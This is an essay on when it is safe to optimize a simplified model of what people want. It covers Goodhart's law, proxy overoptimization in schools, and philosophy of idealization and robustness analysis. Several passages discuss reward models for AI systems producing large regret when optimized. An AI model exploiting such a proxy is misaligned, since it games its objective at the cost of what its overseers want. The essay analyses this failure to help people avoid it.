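# When it is safe to optimize an idealized model of what humans want

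## Models of what people want, and what it means to optimize them

People who make decisions for others usually work from a simplified description of what those others want. Governments judge welfare by gross domestic product, and education authorities judge schools by test scores. The people who use such a description generally know that it leaves things out and makes some false assumptions. This need not matter, since physicists, biologists and economists regularly reason successfully from false assumptions, and philosophers of science have worked out a good deal about when the conclusions hold up. It is much less clear what happens when someone searches for the option that scores highest on a simplified description of what people want.

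A value model is an explicit description, usually a mathematical function, that scores outcomes by how much people want them. For example, a school authority that wants its pupils to be well educated might use their average score on a yearly exam as its value model. The true value of an outcome is how good it is by the standards behind the model. For the authority, those standards might include understanding, curiosity and the pupils' prospects as adults, even if nobody has written them down or fully knows them. The philosopher Sven Neth writes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming) that we don't have to believe each outcome has a single correct number. Some of his results require only that outcomes have an order from worse to better.

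An idealization is an assumption that the modeller makes deliberately, knowing it is false. The authority's model contains at least one, since it treats any two pupils with the same score as equally well educated. If the authority then makes the average score its goal and stops asking about education directly, the score becomes a proxy, which is a value model that someone optimizes in place of true value.

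The authority's feasible set is all the outcomes it can bring about with its money, staff and legal powers. Optimization pressure is how hard it pushes for high scores. An authority that compares two timetables applies a little, while one that searches thousands of ways to run a school, and closes the schools that score badly, applies a lot. Regret is the true value of the best feasible outcome minus the true value of the outcome chosen. If *u* is true value and *s\** is the feasible outcome with the highest proxy score, then optimizing the proxy produces a regret of max *u*(*s*) − *u*(*s\**), where the maximum is over every outcome *s* in the feasible set.

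### Two meanings of "idealized"

Writers on values use the word "idealized" in two ways. One comes from the study of scientific models. *Idealisation*, a chapter of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, describes an idealisation as a statement that, strictly speaking, does not apply to the real world but captures an important aspect of it. Biologists who model foxes and hares treat all the foxes as identical, and economists assume that consumers are rational. A physicist calculating a skydiver's speed may assume the fall takes place in a vacuum. This introduces little error for the first few seconds, but after a minute the calculated speed is far too high, because air resistance has already stopped the real skydiver from accelerating.

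The other use comes from ethics, where idealizing a person's wants means improving them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. The marriage would do her no good. Sobel cites philosophers from Mill and Sidgwick to Harsanyi and Railton who have looked instead to what people would want if they were fully informed about their options. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general view "idealizing subjectivism" and doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard of value, partly because it may be circular or may give no determinate answer.

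The philosopher David Enoch has objected that the view lacks a rationale for preferring informed desires. People put a fresh battery in a watch so that it will track the time, which does not depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make things good for them, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to track. Sobel replies that information gives the person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like, which is reason enough to prefer informed desires.

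Scientific idealization makes a description less accurate for convenience, whereas ethical idealization tries to correct the wants themselves. The danger in optimizing a false model comes from scientific idealization. The danger remains even if the ethical theory is right, because anyone who equates true value with what people would want if they were fully informed still has to simplify those wants to model them.

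### Explaining, comparing and choosing the best

Whether a model is good enough depends on what it is used for. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, counts a model as adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given context are very likely to achieve that purpose. On this view, a model's success at one purpose may be weak evidence that it is adequate for another.

A model of what people value can be used to explain a pattern, to compare two ordinary options, or to pick the best option from a huge set, and each use requires more of the model than the one before. Suppose an economist assumes that parents care only about test scores. The assumption is false, but it may explain well enough why houses near high-scoring schools cost more, as long as scores matter to many buyers and nothing else cancels their effect. A parent who uses scores to choose between two nearby schools needs the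 model to rank that pair correctly, so whatever the scores omit must be similar in both schools, or at least must not outweigh the difference in scores. An authority that searches every possible way of running a school needs the model to be right about the option it ranks highest, which may be a kind of school that nobody has seen.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that shows the gap between comparing options and choosing the best one. The example is about an AI system with three possible answers to a question, but the same numbers can also describe three teaching plans. Suppose that 49% of schools follow plan A, 49% follow plan B, and the remaining 2% drill their pupils on old exam papers. The true values of the plans are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives a weight of 0.6 to true value and 0.4 to an irrelevant quality, on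 which the plans rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. It therefore scores plan A at 0.62, plan B at 0.48 and drilling at 0.64.

In ordinary use this model looks excellent. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with true value across schools, and it correctly orders about 92% of random pairs of schools with different plans. But it gives the highest score to drilling, the worst of the three plans. An authority that follows the model and imposes drilling everywhere gets a true value of 0.4 and a regret of 0.5, while copying the plan of a school picked at random would give 0.74 on average.

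The damage depends on how hard the authority optimizes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents optimization pressure by a number *k*. In one version of the definition, the optimizer takes the ordinary frequency of each option, multiplies it by *e* raised to the power of *k* times the option's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *k* = 0 the frequencies stay the same, and as *k* grows the optimizer picks the highest-scoring option more often. For the three teaching plans, this gives the following results.

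| Pressure (*k*) | Share of schools that drill | Average model score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 500 | over 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimization pressure helps because it moves schools from plan B to plan A. Past a certain point, called overoptimization, the score keeps rising slowly while true value falls.

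The model passes its tests because drilling is rare and hardly appears in them, but a search for the maximum selects it. Even an unbiased model overstates, on average, the value of the option it ranks highest, and the overstatement grows with the number of options. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With three plans, the highest estimate overstates the true value by 0.85 on average; with thirty, by about 2. This does no harm when the plans are equally good, but when they differ, errors of that size can rank a poor plan above a good one.

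Mathematical results confirm that the gap is general. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the error rate in pairwise comparisons gives no ceiling on regret that holds for all problems. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which are value models learned from people's judgements and used to train an AI system or select its outputs. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to large regret, mainly because optimizing shifts the system towards outputs unlike those in the data. The paper also proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case, but how low it must be depends on the problem, and no fixed level is safe for all problems.

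Comparison tests are still useful. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well those models pick the best of several sampled answers. It predicted the results of full training less completely, since those also depended on whether the reward model and the system being trained came from the same family of models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for picking the best of a sample, however wrong its numerical scores are.

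### Goodhart's law

The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was thinking of monetary policy, where financial institutions can respond to controls by inventing new types of asset. The more general version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. McIntyre (2000) credits this version to Marilyn Strathern, who followed Keith Hoskin's 1996 work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the law as popular wisdom that researchers have only recently begun to formalize, and cites work in which it holds in some cases and fails in others.

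Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The schools with the highest scores include many that were lucky on the day, so their true quality tends to fall short of what the scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and goal, such as a school that teaches only the exam. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's intervention breaks the link, as when the person in charge alters the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own goals, as when head teachers keep weak pupils out of the exam to protect a school's rating.

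These mechanisms differ in how much harm they do. Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional Goodhart is unavoidable for any inexact measure, but in their simple model a stricter cut-off on the proxy still raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than it appears to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to overcome because one can use the usual rules of probability to discount high scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is abrupt.

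Texas ran something close to the school example in the 1990s. The state rated high schools by the share of tenth-grade students who passed exams in mathematics, reading and writing, and it raised the minimum pass rate by five percentage points a year. Pass rates in tenth-grade mathematics rose from 57% to 78% over six years. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) compares year groups in the same school that faced different degrees of pressure, and follows the students into adulthood. In schools that risked the lowest rating, pressure raised students' mathematics scores, and the same students were later more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned around 1% more at age 25. Pressure had no effect on scores in schools that were close to a high rating, and the weakest students there went on to get less education and lower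 pay. Deming and colleagues found strong though indirect evidence that these schools had moved weak students into special education, so that their results would not count toward the rating.

So the same proxy, in the same state and the same years, did good in some schools and harm in others. According to the economic theory behind the study, an incentive is worth having if the actions people take to raise the measure also raise the outcome that matters, and those actions can differ between schools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues, on more abstract grounds, that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the goal, but that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized. The result depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

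Whether the top choice of a false model is still a good choice depends partly on what "good" means. It can mean close to the best feasible outcome (low regret) or better than the present state of affairs. Neth separates the two because a proxy that falls well short of the best outcome may still improve on what people have now. The second standard is easier to meet. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can lead to an improvement on the present if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough.

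## When a false assumption does no harm

Economists sometimes assume that a country has no exports or imports. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, points out that they are not claiming this is true. They may mean that trade is too small to matter for their question, that the model applies only to countries with little trade, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version of the model will include trade. Any of these claims can be true even though the assumption is false.

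However, convenient mathematics is no reason to believe the answer. Ignoring air resistance works well enough for a falling cannonball but not for a feather, and for a skydiver it works only for the first few seconds. Philosophers of science have proposed several tests for telling when a false assumption is harmless.

Value models need the same tests. Many assume that preferences are independent, meaning that how much people want more of one thing does not depend on how much they have of another. The modeller can then score each thing separately and add up the scores. The assumption is often false. For example, textbooks are worth more to a class that has a teacher.

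Suppose a school authority spends equal amounts on teaching and books. Let *t* and *b* be the fractional changes in the two budgets. In the authority's value model, the gain is 1.2*t* + 0.8*b*. If the authority has no extra money, any increase for teaching must come from books, so *b* = −*t* and the modelled gain is 0.4*t*, which is largest when it buys no books at all. But suppose the value of each actually depends on the other, so the true gain also includes an interaction term, *t* × *b*. The true gain is then 0.4*t* − *t*².

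| Share of book budget moved to teaching | Gain according to the model | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

True value is highest when the authority moves 20% of the book budget. Moving more than 40% leaves the pupils worse off than they are now.

### Simplifications that scientists can later correct

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin used the term "Galilean idealization" for simplifying a problem to make it solvable, with the expectation of putting the complications back later. Galileo had no vacuum in which to study falling bodies. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) recounts that he used the least resistance he could find and assumed that this was close enough to a vacuum.

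Another of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes in detail. Bohr assumed that the electron orbits a motionless nucleus and obeys Newton's mechanics, although real electrons move fast enough for relativity to have a small effect. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model, and the new version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, a slight splitting of its lines. For slow electrons it gave the same results as Bohr's. McMullin took this kind of success as evidence that the original model was roughly right about the atom. If it had merely happened to fit the data, there would be no reason to expect a correction to produce a new and accurate prediction.

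Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, quotes a simpler test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober. They call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the value the model predicts.

For the school authority, correcting the model means adding the interaction term. If the authority is deciding whether to move a tenth of the book budget, the correction reduces the gain from 0.04 to 0.03, so the answer is still yes and the assumption of independence passes the test. The assumption fails the test when the authority wants to find the best budget, because the correction changes the answer from eliminating spending on books to cutting it by a fifth.

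Value models are also harder to correct than models in physics. A physicist who left air resistance out of a pendulum model knows where to add it, because the theory includes an equation for the forces. The authority has no comparable theory of how books and teaching interact. It would also have many interactions to consider, since twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### Factors that make no difference

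Some idealizations are useful even when scientists could remove them. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) classifies idealizations by what modellers are trying to achieve. Galilean idealization is temporary, because better computers and mathematics should make it unnecessary. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one meets all their goals. The US National Weather Service, for instance, has used three conflicting models because it gets better forecasts by using them together. Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to whether something happens and to its essential character. Scientists have no reason to reverse it, because leaving out the other causes makes the explanation clearer.

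Weisberg's main example of the minimalist approach is the work of Michael Strevens. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists often explain the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions do not affect the prediction. Strevens says the purpose of the false assumption is to show that collisions are irrelevant. To test whether a factor matters, he removes it from a correct causal model. If the model no longer entails the phenomenon, the factor is a difference-maker.

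Strevens's test gives different answers for different questions about the school budget. Suppose someone asks why schools improved after moving a tenth of their book budget to teaching. The model entails an improvement with or without the interaction, so the interaction is not a difference-maker. But an explanation of why good schools keep buying books needs the interaction, because without it the model implies that the best schools would buy none.

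Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, proposes a related test that can apply even when nobody knows how to remove the falsehood. He asks whether the model would still predict successfully if its false details were different but certain true features stayed the same. In his toy example, a model represents a structure as four points, each linked to three others, while the real structure has six points, each also with three links. If the laws of nature make the structure's behaviour depend only on the number of links per point, the wrong number of points does no harm. Saatsi adds the condition that only structures with fewer than eight points behave this way, so the error is harmless only within that range.

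The same approach can measure how wrong the model can be before a conclusion about the school budget fails. Let *c* be the strength of the interaction, so that the true gain is 0.4*t* − *ct*². Moving a tenth of the book budget is an improvement for any *c* below 4, but moving all of it is an improvement only if *c* is below 0.4. The authority can therefore be quite wrong about the interaction and still be right about the small change. Comparing several models in this way is a simple form of robustness analysis.

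### Minimal models and universality

Strevens and Weisberg expect a good model to be accurate about the causes that matter. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain without this accuracy. One example is the lattice gas, in which point particles jump between the nodes of a hexagonal grid. When particles meet at a node with zero total momentum, they turn 60 degrees and move on. No real fluid is made of such particles, but a computer simulation with a large number of them reproduces many of the large-scale patterns of real flow.

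Batterman and Rice explain this through universality, which means that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. Physicists group such systems into universality classes. They can sometimes use renormalization to show that two systems belong to the same class. This mathematical procedure repeatedly replaces a description with a coarser one, revealing which details don't affect the large-scale behaviour. The lattice gas is a reliable guide to real fluids because renormalization shows that they belong to the same class, even though it hardly resembles them.

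Batterman and Rice's biological example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which explains why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation of 100 males and 200 females has 1,000 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average ten offspring each and the females five. A son therefore gives his parents twice as many grandchildren, on average, as a daughter does. If parents pass on a tendency to have more sons or more daughters, natural selection will favour those who have more sons. Males become more common until the advantage disappears, which happens at equal numbers if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

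If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, a population of 100 males and 200 females is in balance. A son brings his parents ten grandchildren on average and a daughter brings five, so parents get the same number of grandchildren for the same resources. In general, selection equalizes the total resources that parents put into each sex. The argument works whether each male has one mate or a few males have nearly all of them, because only the average matters. One model can therefore cover fish, birds and mammals, even though it treats the population as very large and ignores most differences between species.

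The assumption that males compete for mates across the whole population does matter. In some wasps, the offspring of a few mothers mate with one another before the daughters fly away, so a mother's extra sons mostly compete with their own brothers. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if *n* mothers share a site, in the simplest case selection favours a proportion of sons equal to (*n* − 1)/2*n*. That is 45% for ten mothers and 25% for two. As *n* grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's one half.

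Marc Lange objected in 2015 that universality does not explain as much as Batterman and Rice think. If the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the behaviour of the lattice gas equally well, which seems wrong. Lange also argued that their account risks collapsing into the view they oppose, that a model explains through features it shares with the real system. These are objections to a theory of explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether a result carries over from the model can still rely on a proof that the details are irrelevant, as long as the real system meets the proof's conditions.

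For the school budget, calculus provides a proof of this kind. However the value of a school depends on teaching and books, as long as it varies smoothly, a small enough change in spending affects it almost exactly as two fixed weights would imply. The error shrinks with the square of the change, so a change a tenth as large has about a hundredth of the error. The proof does not show that fixed weights are accurate for large changes.

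### Models of what could happen

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff uses "minimal model" in a more modest sense. His example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white residents start at random places in an imaginary city and move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. The city can become sharply segregated even when residents are satisfied with a little over a third of their neighbours sharing their colour. Schelling left out house prices, incomes and the cost of moving. Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that economists can learn from the model even if it does not represent any real city. People who believed that only strong racial hostility could produce segregation have to give up that belief, because much weaker preferences can produce it in the model.

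Mäki notes that this use of "minimal model" is unusual, since minimal models normally represent at least one real cause. He treats Schelling's model as an account of how segregation could arise. Such an account can still matter for policy, because a government has less reason to assume that residents want segregation if it may have arisen without anyone wanting it.

Rohwer and Rice make a similar case for the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals often hold back in fights. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, while a Dove retreats from any opponent that attacks. Suppose the winner gains *V* and an injured animal loses *C*, which is larger than *V*. The two strategies do equally well when the proportion of Hawks is *V*/*C*, so if an injured animal loses five times what the winner gains, a fifth of the animals will be Hawks. The model assumes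 an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Rohwer and Rice say that it need not describe any actual species accurately, because its purpose is to show that selection among individuals could produce restraint. They propose adding this kind of idealization to Weisberg's three.

False assumptions do little harm to a conclusion about what is possible, as long as the imagined case is not too far-fetched. But such a conclusion is not much help in choosing a budget. An authority might learn from a model that independent preferences could lead parents to favour more teaching, and still not know what real parents want or how much teaching would be too much.

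### Rice's objection

Most of these tests assume that the false parts of a model can be separated from the true ones. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that this is often impossible. He identifies three assumptions behind the usual accounts: that the real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant features. He disputes the second and third and sets the first aside.

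Rice's example of a model that cannot be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. To derive it from the motion of molecules, physicists assume that the molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions let them use the mathematics of the bell curve. Rice argues that removing the assumptions leaves no accurate part of the model to provide the explanation. He calls such a model a holistic distortion because it misrepresents the system as a whole.

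Even when a model's true and false parts can be separated, the false parts may concern things that matter. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics gives the proportions of a population that carry each combination of two versions of a gene. If the versions have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the proportions are 36%, 48% and 16%. The model assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. Chance alone shifts gene frequencies in every finite population, so assuming an infinite one leaves out something that affects every real population.

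Rice still thinks that biologists and physicists can justify using these models by the information the models provide, and that universality is one way to connect the models to the real world. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, similarly argues that idealizations that are not of the harmless kind can help to explain.

One of Rice's cases is itself a model of maximization. Eider ducks in the Arctic dive for mussels, and they often dive most at the start and end of a foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Biologists divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps and calculated which pattern of diving and resting would gain the most energy, allowing for digestion time. The calculated pattern matched the ducks' behaviour better than simpler models did. The biologists used energy as a stand-in for evolutionary fitness, which also depends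 on much else. Leaving out those other factors did not undermine the explanation of what ducks already do, but it might well matter if someone used the model to breed ducks for energy intake alone.

Rice's objection applies to the school authority's weights. If the authority drops the assumption of independence, it can't simply keep the figure of 0.8 for books. With the interaction included, an extra unit of spending on books is worth 0.8 + *t*, which rises to 1.8 once the whole book budget has gone to teaching. A fixed weight for books only makes sense if preferences are independent, or if spending stays close to its present level.

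### Checking a model without reversing every simplification

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question the idea that scientists can justify a model by undoing its simplifications. Scientists rarely begin with a full description of the world and then remove details, so they have no series of steps to reverse. Luo and Chua accept this criticism but still think scientists must check their idealizations. They propose comparing a model with something more realistic, which may also contain falsehoods. How close the two must be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

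Sometimes the idealized model and a more realistic one belong to the same mathematical family. Luo and Chua's example is the ideal gas law, on which they disagree with Rice. The van der Waals equation, (*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*, adds the numbers *a*, for the attraction between molecules, and *b*, for the space they occupy. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the pressures from the two equations differ by about 0.4% when one mole of gas fills 25 litres, and by about 11% when it fills one litre. The van der Waals equation is still an idealization, but comparing the two shows where the simpler law is safe to use. Rice is right that some assumptions of the ideal gas law underlie the whole derivation, but physicists can still correct two of them and measure the effect.

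When no such family is available, scientists can look for the same result in a different kind of model. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and implied that each contains a singularity, where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced this result. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Their proofs used a different definition of a singularity, but Luo and Chua think the two concepts are close enough for the proofs to support the earlier result.

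Scientists can also improve a model in steps and compare each version with measurements. Newton's theory of gravity at first seemed to account for only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation further and accounted for the rest, which turned an apparent failure into strong evidence for the theory. Bohr's model of the atom matched a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, but as experiments moved on to new cases, no refinement could remove the remaining errors.

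The school authority could use all three methods. It could add an interaction term to find out how far it can safely shift spending, much as the van der Waals equation shows when a gas is too dense for the simpler law. It could ask parents to compare whole schools, instead of scoring books and teaching separately, to see whether they still favour more teaching. It could also compare the model's scores with how well pupils do. If the model overrates schools more as their spending becomes more lopsided, the authority has good reason to suspect an interaction.

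These checks work best for budgets like those schools already have. If most schools spend about the same amount on books, the authority may conclude that the interaction is negligible, which is true for small changes. But the model ranks a school with no books highest, and as with the drilling plan, ordinary schools are a poor test of that option.

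## Testing a conclusion by changing the assumptions behind it

A school authority may not know how strongly books and teaching interact, but it can check whether its conclusion holds for every plausible strength. Robustness analysis extends this check to the model's other assumptions. The modeller tries to derive the same result from different assumptions to find out which ones it depends on.

The biologist Richard Levins introduced the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) because biologists had to simplify their models and could not always tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. He estimated that a faithful model of interacting, evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations, and the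 solution would be too complicated to understand.

Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different, independent simplifications, none of them strictly true. He called the shared result a robust theorem if all the models led to similar results.

His main example is about how specialized a species becomes. Suppose two kinds of conditions are equally common. A specialist leaves 3 offspring under one kind and 0.2 under the other, while a generalist leaves 1.5 under both. If every animal spends half its life in each kind, the specialist averages 1.6 offspring, slightly more than the generalist. But if the conditions alternate between generations, the numbers multiply, so over two generations the specialist's line shrinks to 0.6 times its original size while the generalist's grows to 2.25 times. Variety in space can therefore favour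 specialists even when uncertainty over time favours generalists.

Levins reached this conclusion from three models. One has two separate environments, another has a continuous range of them, and the third adds the inheritance of a single gene. The first two leave out genetics, so Levins used the third to check whether natural selection could produce what they predicted.

He also gave an example of a result that fails the test. Biologists had used a standard equation for population growth to derive the claim that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. Levins pointed out that adding a term for animals killed by outside predators can reverse this result. If the environment can support 1,000 animals and the predators kill them at a rate of 0.1, a species with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500 animals, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

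### The Volterra principle

Philosophers who write about robustness usually discuss a result from the 1920s. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic Sea during the First World War, when there was less fishing. He and Alfred Lotka independently arrived at the same model. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, their rates of change are:

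*x*′ = α*x* − β*xy*

*y*′ = −γ*y* + δ*xy*

Here α is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, and γ is the death rate of the predators when there are no prey. β and δ measure how much each encounter between the species reduces the prey population and increases the predator population, respectively.

In this model both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a full cycle the prey population returns to its starting size, so its growth rate per animal, α − β*y*, must average zero. The predators therefore average α/β, and by the same reasoning the prey average γ/δ. With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there are 50 prey and 10 predators on average.

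Now suppose someone spreads a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2. The prey's growth rate falls to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises to 0.7. The averages become 70 prey and 8 predators, so there are more prey even though the poison kills them. Predators now die faster and need more prey to keep up their numbers, while the slower-growing prey can feed fewer predators. Fishing has the same effect. When fishing stops, the average number of prey falls from 70 to 50 and the average number of predators rises from 8 to 10, which is the kind of change Volterra wanted to explain.

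According to the Volterra principle, a poison that harms both species increases the prey and reduces the predators. An insecticide that also kills a pest's natural enemies can therefore leave farmers with more pests. In this model, even a poison that killed only the prey would not reduce their average number. At a rate of 0.2, the prey would still average 50, while the predators would fall to an average of 8.

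In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) uses the principle to describe the method in four steps. Modellers first look for a result shared by a varied group of models, then find the common structure that produces it. Third, they interpret that structure as a claim about the world. Fourth, they investigate the conditions under which the structure would fail to produce the result. The outcome is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the common structure is present. In this case the common structure is that the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow, and the number of prey mostly on how fast the predators die.

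One of the models Weisberg compares adds a limit on how many prey the environment can support. The table uses the same numbers as before and sets the limit in the second model to 200 prey.

| Poison rate | Prey, no limit | Predators, no limit | Prey, limit of 200 | Predators, limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 8 | 70 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
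| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit on the prey, the endless cycles disappear and both populations settle down, so the cycles are not a robust result. A mild poison, at a rate of 0.2, increases the prey and reduces the predators in both models, so that effect is robust.

A strong enough poison reduces the number of prey instead of increasing it. In the first model, the prey increase until the poison rate reaches their growth rate of 1. Above that, they die faster than they breed, even without predators, and the predators then starve. In the second model, the reversal happens at a lower poison rate. The predators die out at a rate of 0.5. Beyond that, more poison only harms the prey, and above 0.75 there are fewer prey than with no poison.

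The robust theorem is still true in these cases, but it no longer applies, because it assumes that the predators' death rate controls the number of prey, and a strong poison kills off the predators. An intervention can therefore remove the condition that made its effect predictable.

Suppose a manager wants as many prey as possible and relies on the first model. The best poison rate in that model is just below 1, and at 0.99 it predicts 149 prey. But if the prey are in fact limited to 200, as in the second model, that rate leaves only 2. The first model's best dose would then be disastrous, even though both models predict that a little poison increases the number of prey.

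### Three ways to vary a model

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness and find that the principle has all of them. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the numbers in a model change. Simple algebra shows that the principle has this kind. At a poison rate of *h*, the original model gives an average of (γ + *h*)/δ prey and (α − *h*)/β predators. As long as *h* is below α, the prey average rises with *h* and the predator average falls, whatever positive values the other numbers take.

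A result is structurally robust if it survives changes to the mechanism, such as adding a limit on the prey population or on how much each predator can eat. It is representationally robust if it survives a change in the kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations for whole populations with computer models that follow individual animals, and the principle still held.

These tests differ in how much they reveal. Changing only the numbers in the original model could never have shown that its endless cycles depend on the prey population having no limit, because the cycles appear whatever the numbers are. Computer models of individual animals change much more of the model, because they replace the equation for the total population with rules for how each animal behaves.

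However, models can look more different than they are. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, extends the principle further and argues that the result is one general model, not many independent ones. This makes the principle more secure in one way, because a general proof covers cases nobody has examined separately. It also means counting the models exaggerates the number of separate reasons to believe the principle.

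Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, object that a result is only as credible as the family of models the modeller chose. Their example is a set of models in which weights joined by springs slide on a frictionless surface. Modellers can vary the stiffness of the springs and find behaviour that all the models share, but this gives them no new reason to believe the surface is frictionless. Modellers need grounds for choosing that family before they start.

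### Whether agreement is evidence

Philosophers mainly dispute whether agreement among false models gives any reason to believe a result about the real world. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that if at least one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement does not show that the result is true. Since idealized models are always false, checking whether they agree seems to fail exactly where scientists want to use it. They also suspected Levins of offering a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

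Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a false model usually has true parts, and that the method is meant to find out what follows from them. Suppose all the models share a core *C*, differ in the parts *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and produce the result *R*. If *C* implies *R* when combined with each of the *V*s, and the *V*s cover every admissible possibility, then *C* implies *R* by itself. For example, prey either have a limit or do not. If the result follows in both cases, whatever form the limit takes, we don't need to know which is true.

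In practice modellers can't try every possible assumption, so they have to judge whether they have tried a wide enough range. Levins denied that this method bypasses observation. Biologists rely on observation when they choose the core and when they test its predictions.

#### Transport costs and independent errors

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni developed a more detailed defence. They sort a model's assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the model is about. Galilean assumptions leave out other causes. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics manageable.

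If a result disappears when the modeller adds a cause that the model left out, the modeller has learned that this cause may matter in the world. If the result disappears when the modeller replaces one assumption made for mathematical convenience with another, it may be an artefact of the original assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues regard only the second kind of failure as a problem for the model.

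Their example comes from economic geography. A well-known result is that economic activity gathers in one place when economies of scale are large, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. Some models assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance. Others treat goods like icebergs that partly melt on the way. If a tenth of a shipment melts every 100 kilometres, 100 tonnes become about 73 tonnes after 300 kilometres. Both assumptions are false, but they share the realistic idea that longer journeys cost more. The result follows from either assumption, so it probably does not depend on the straight line or the melting.

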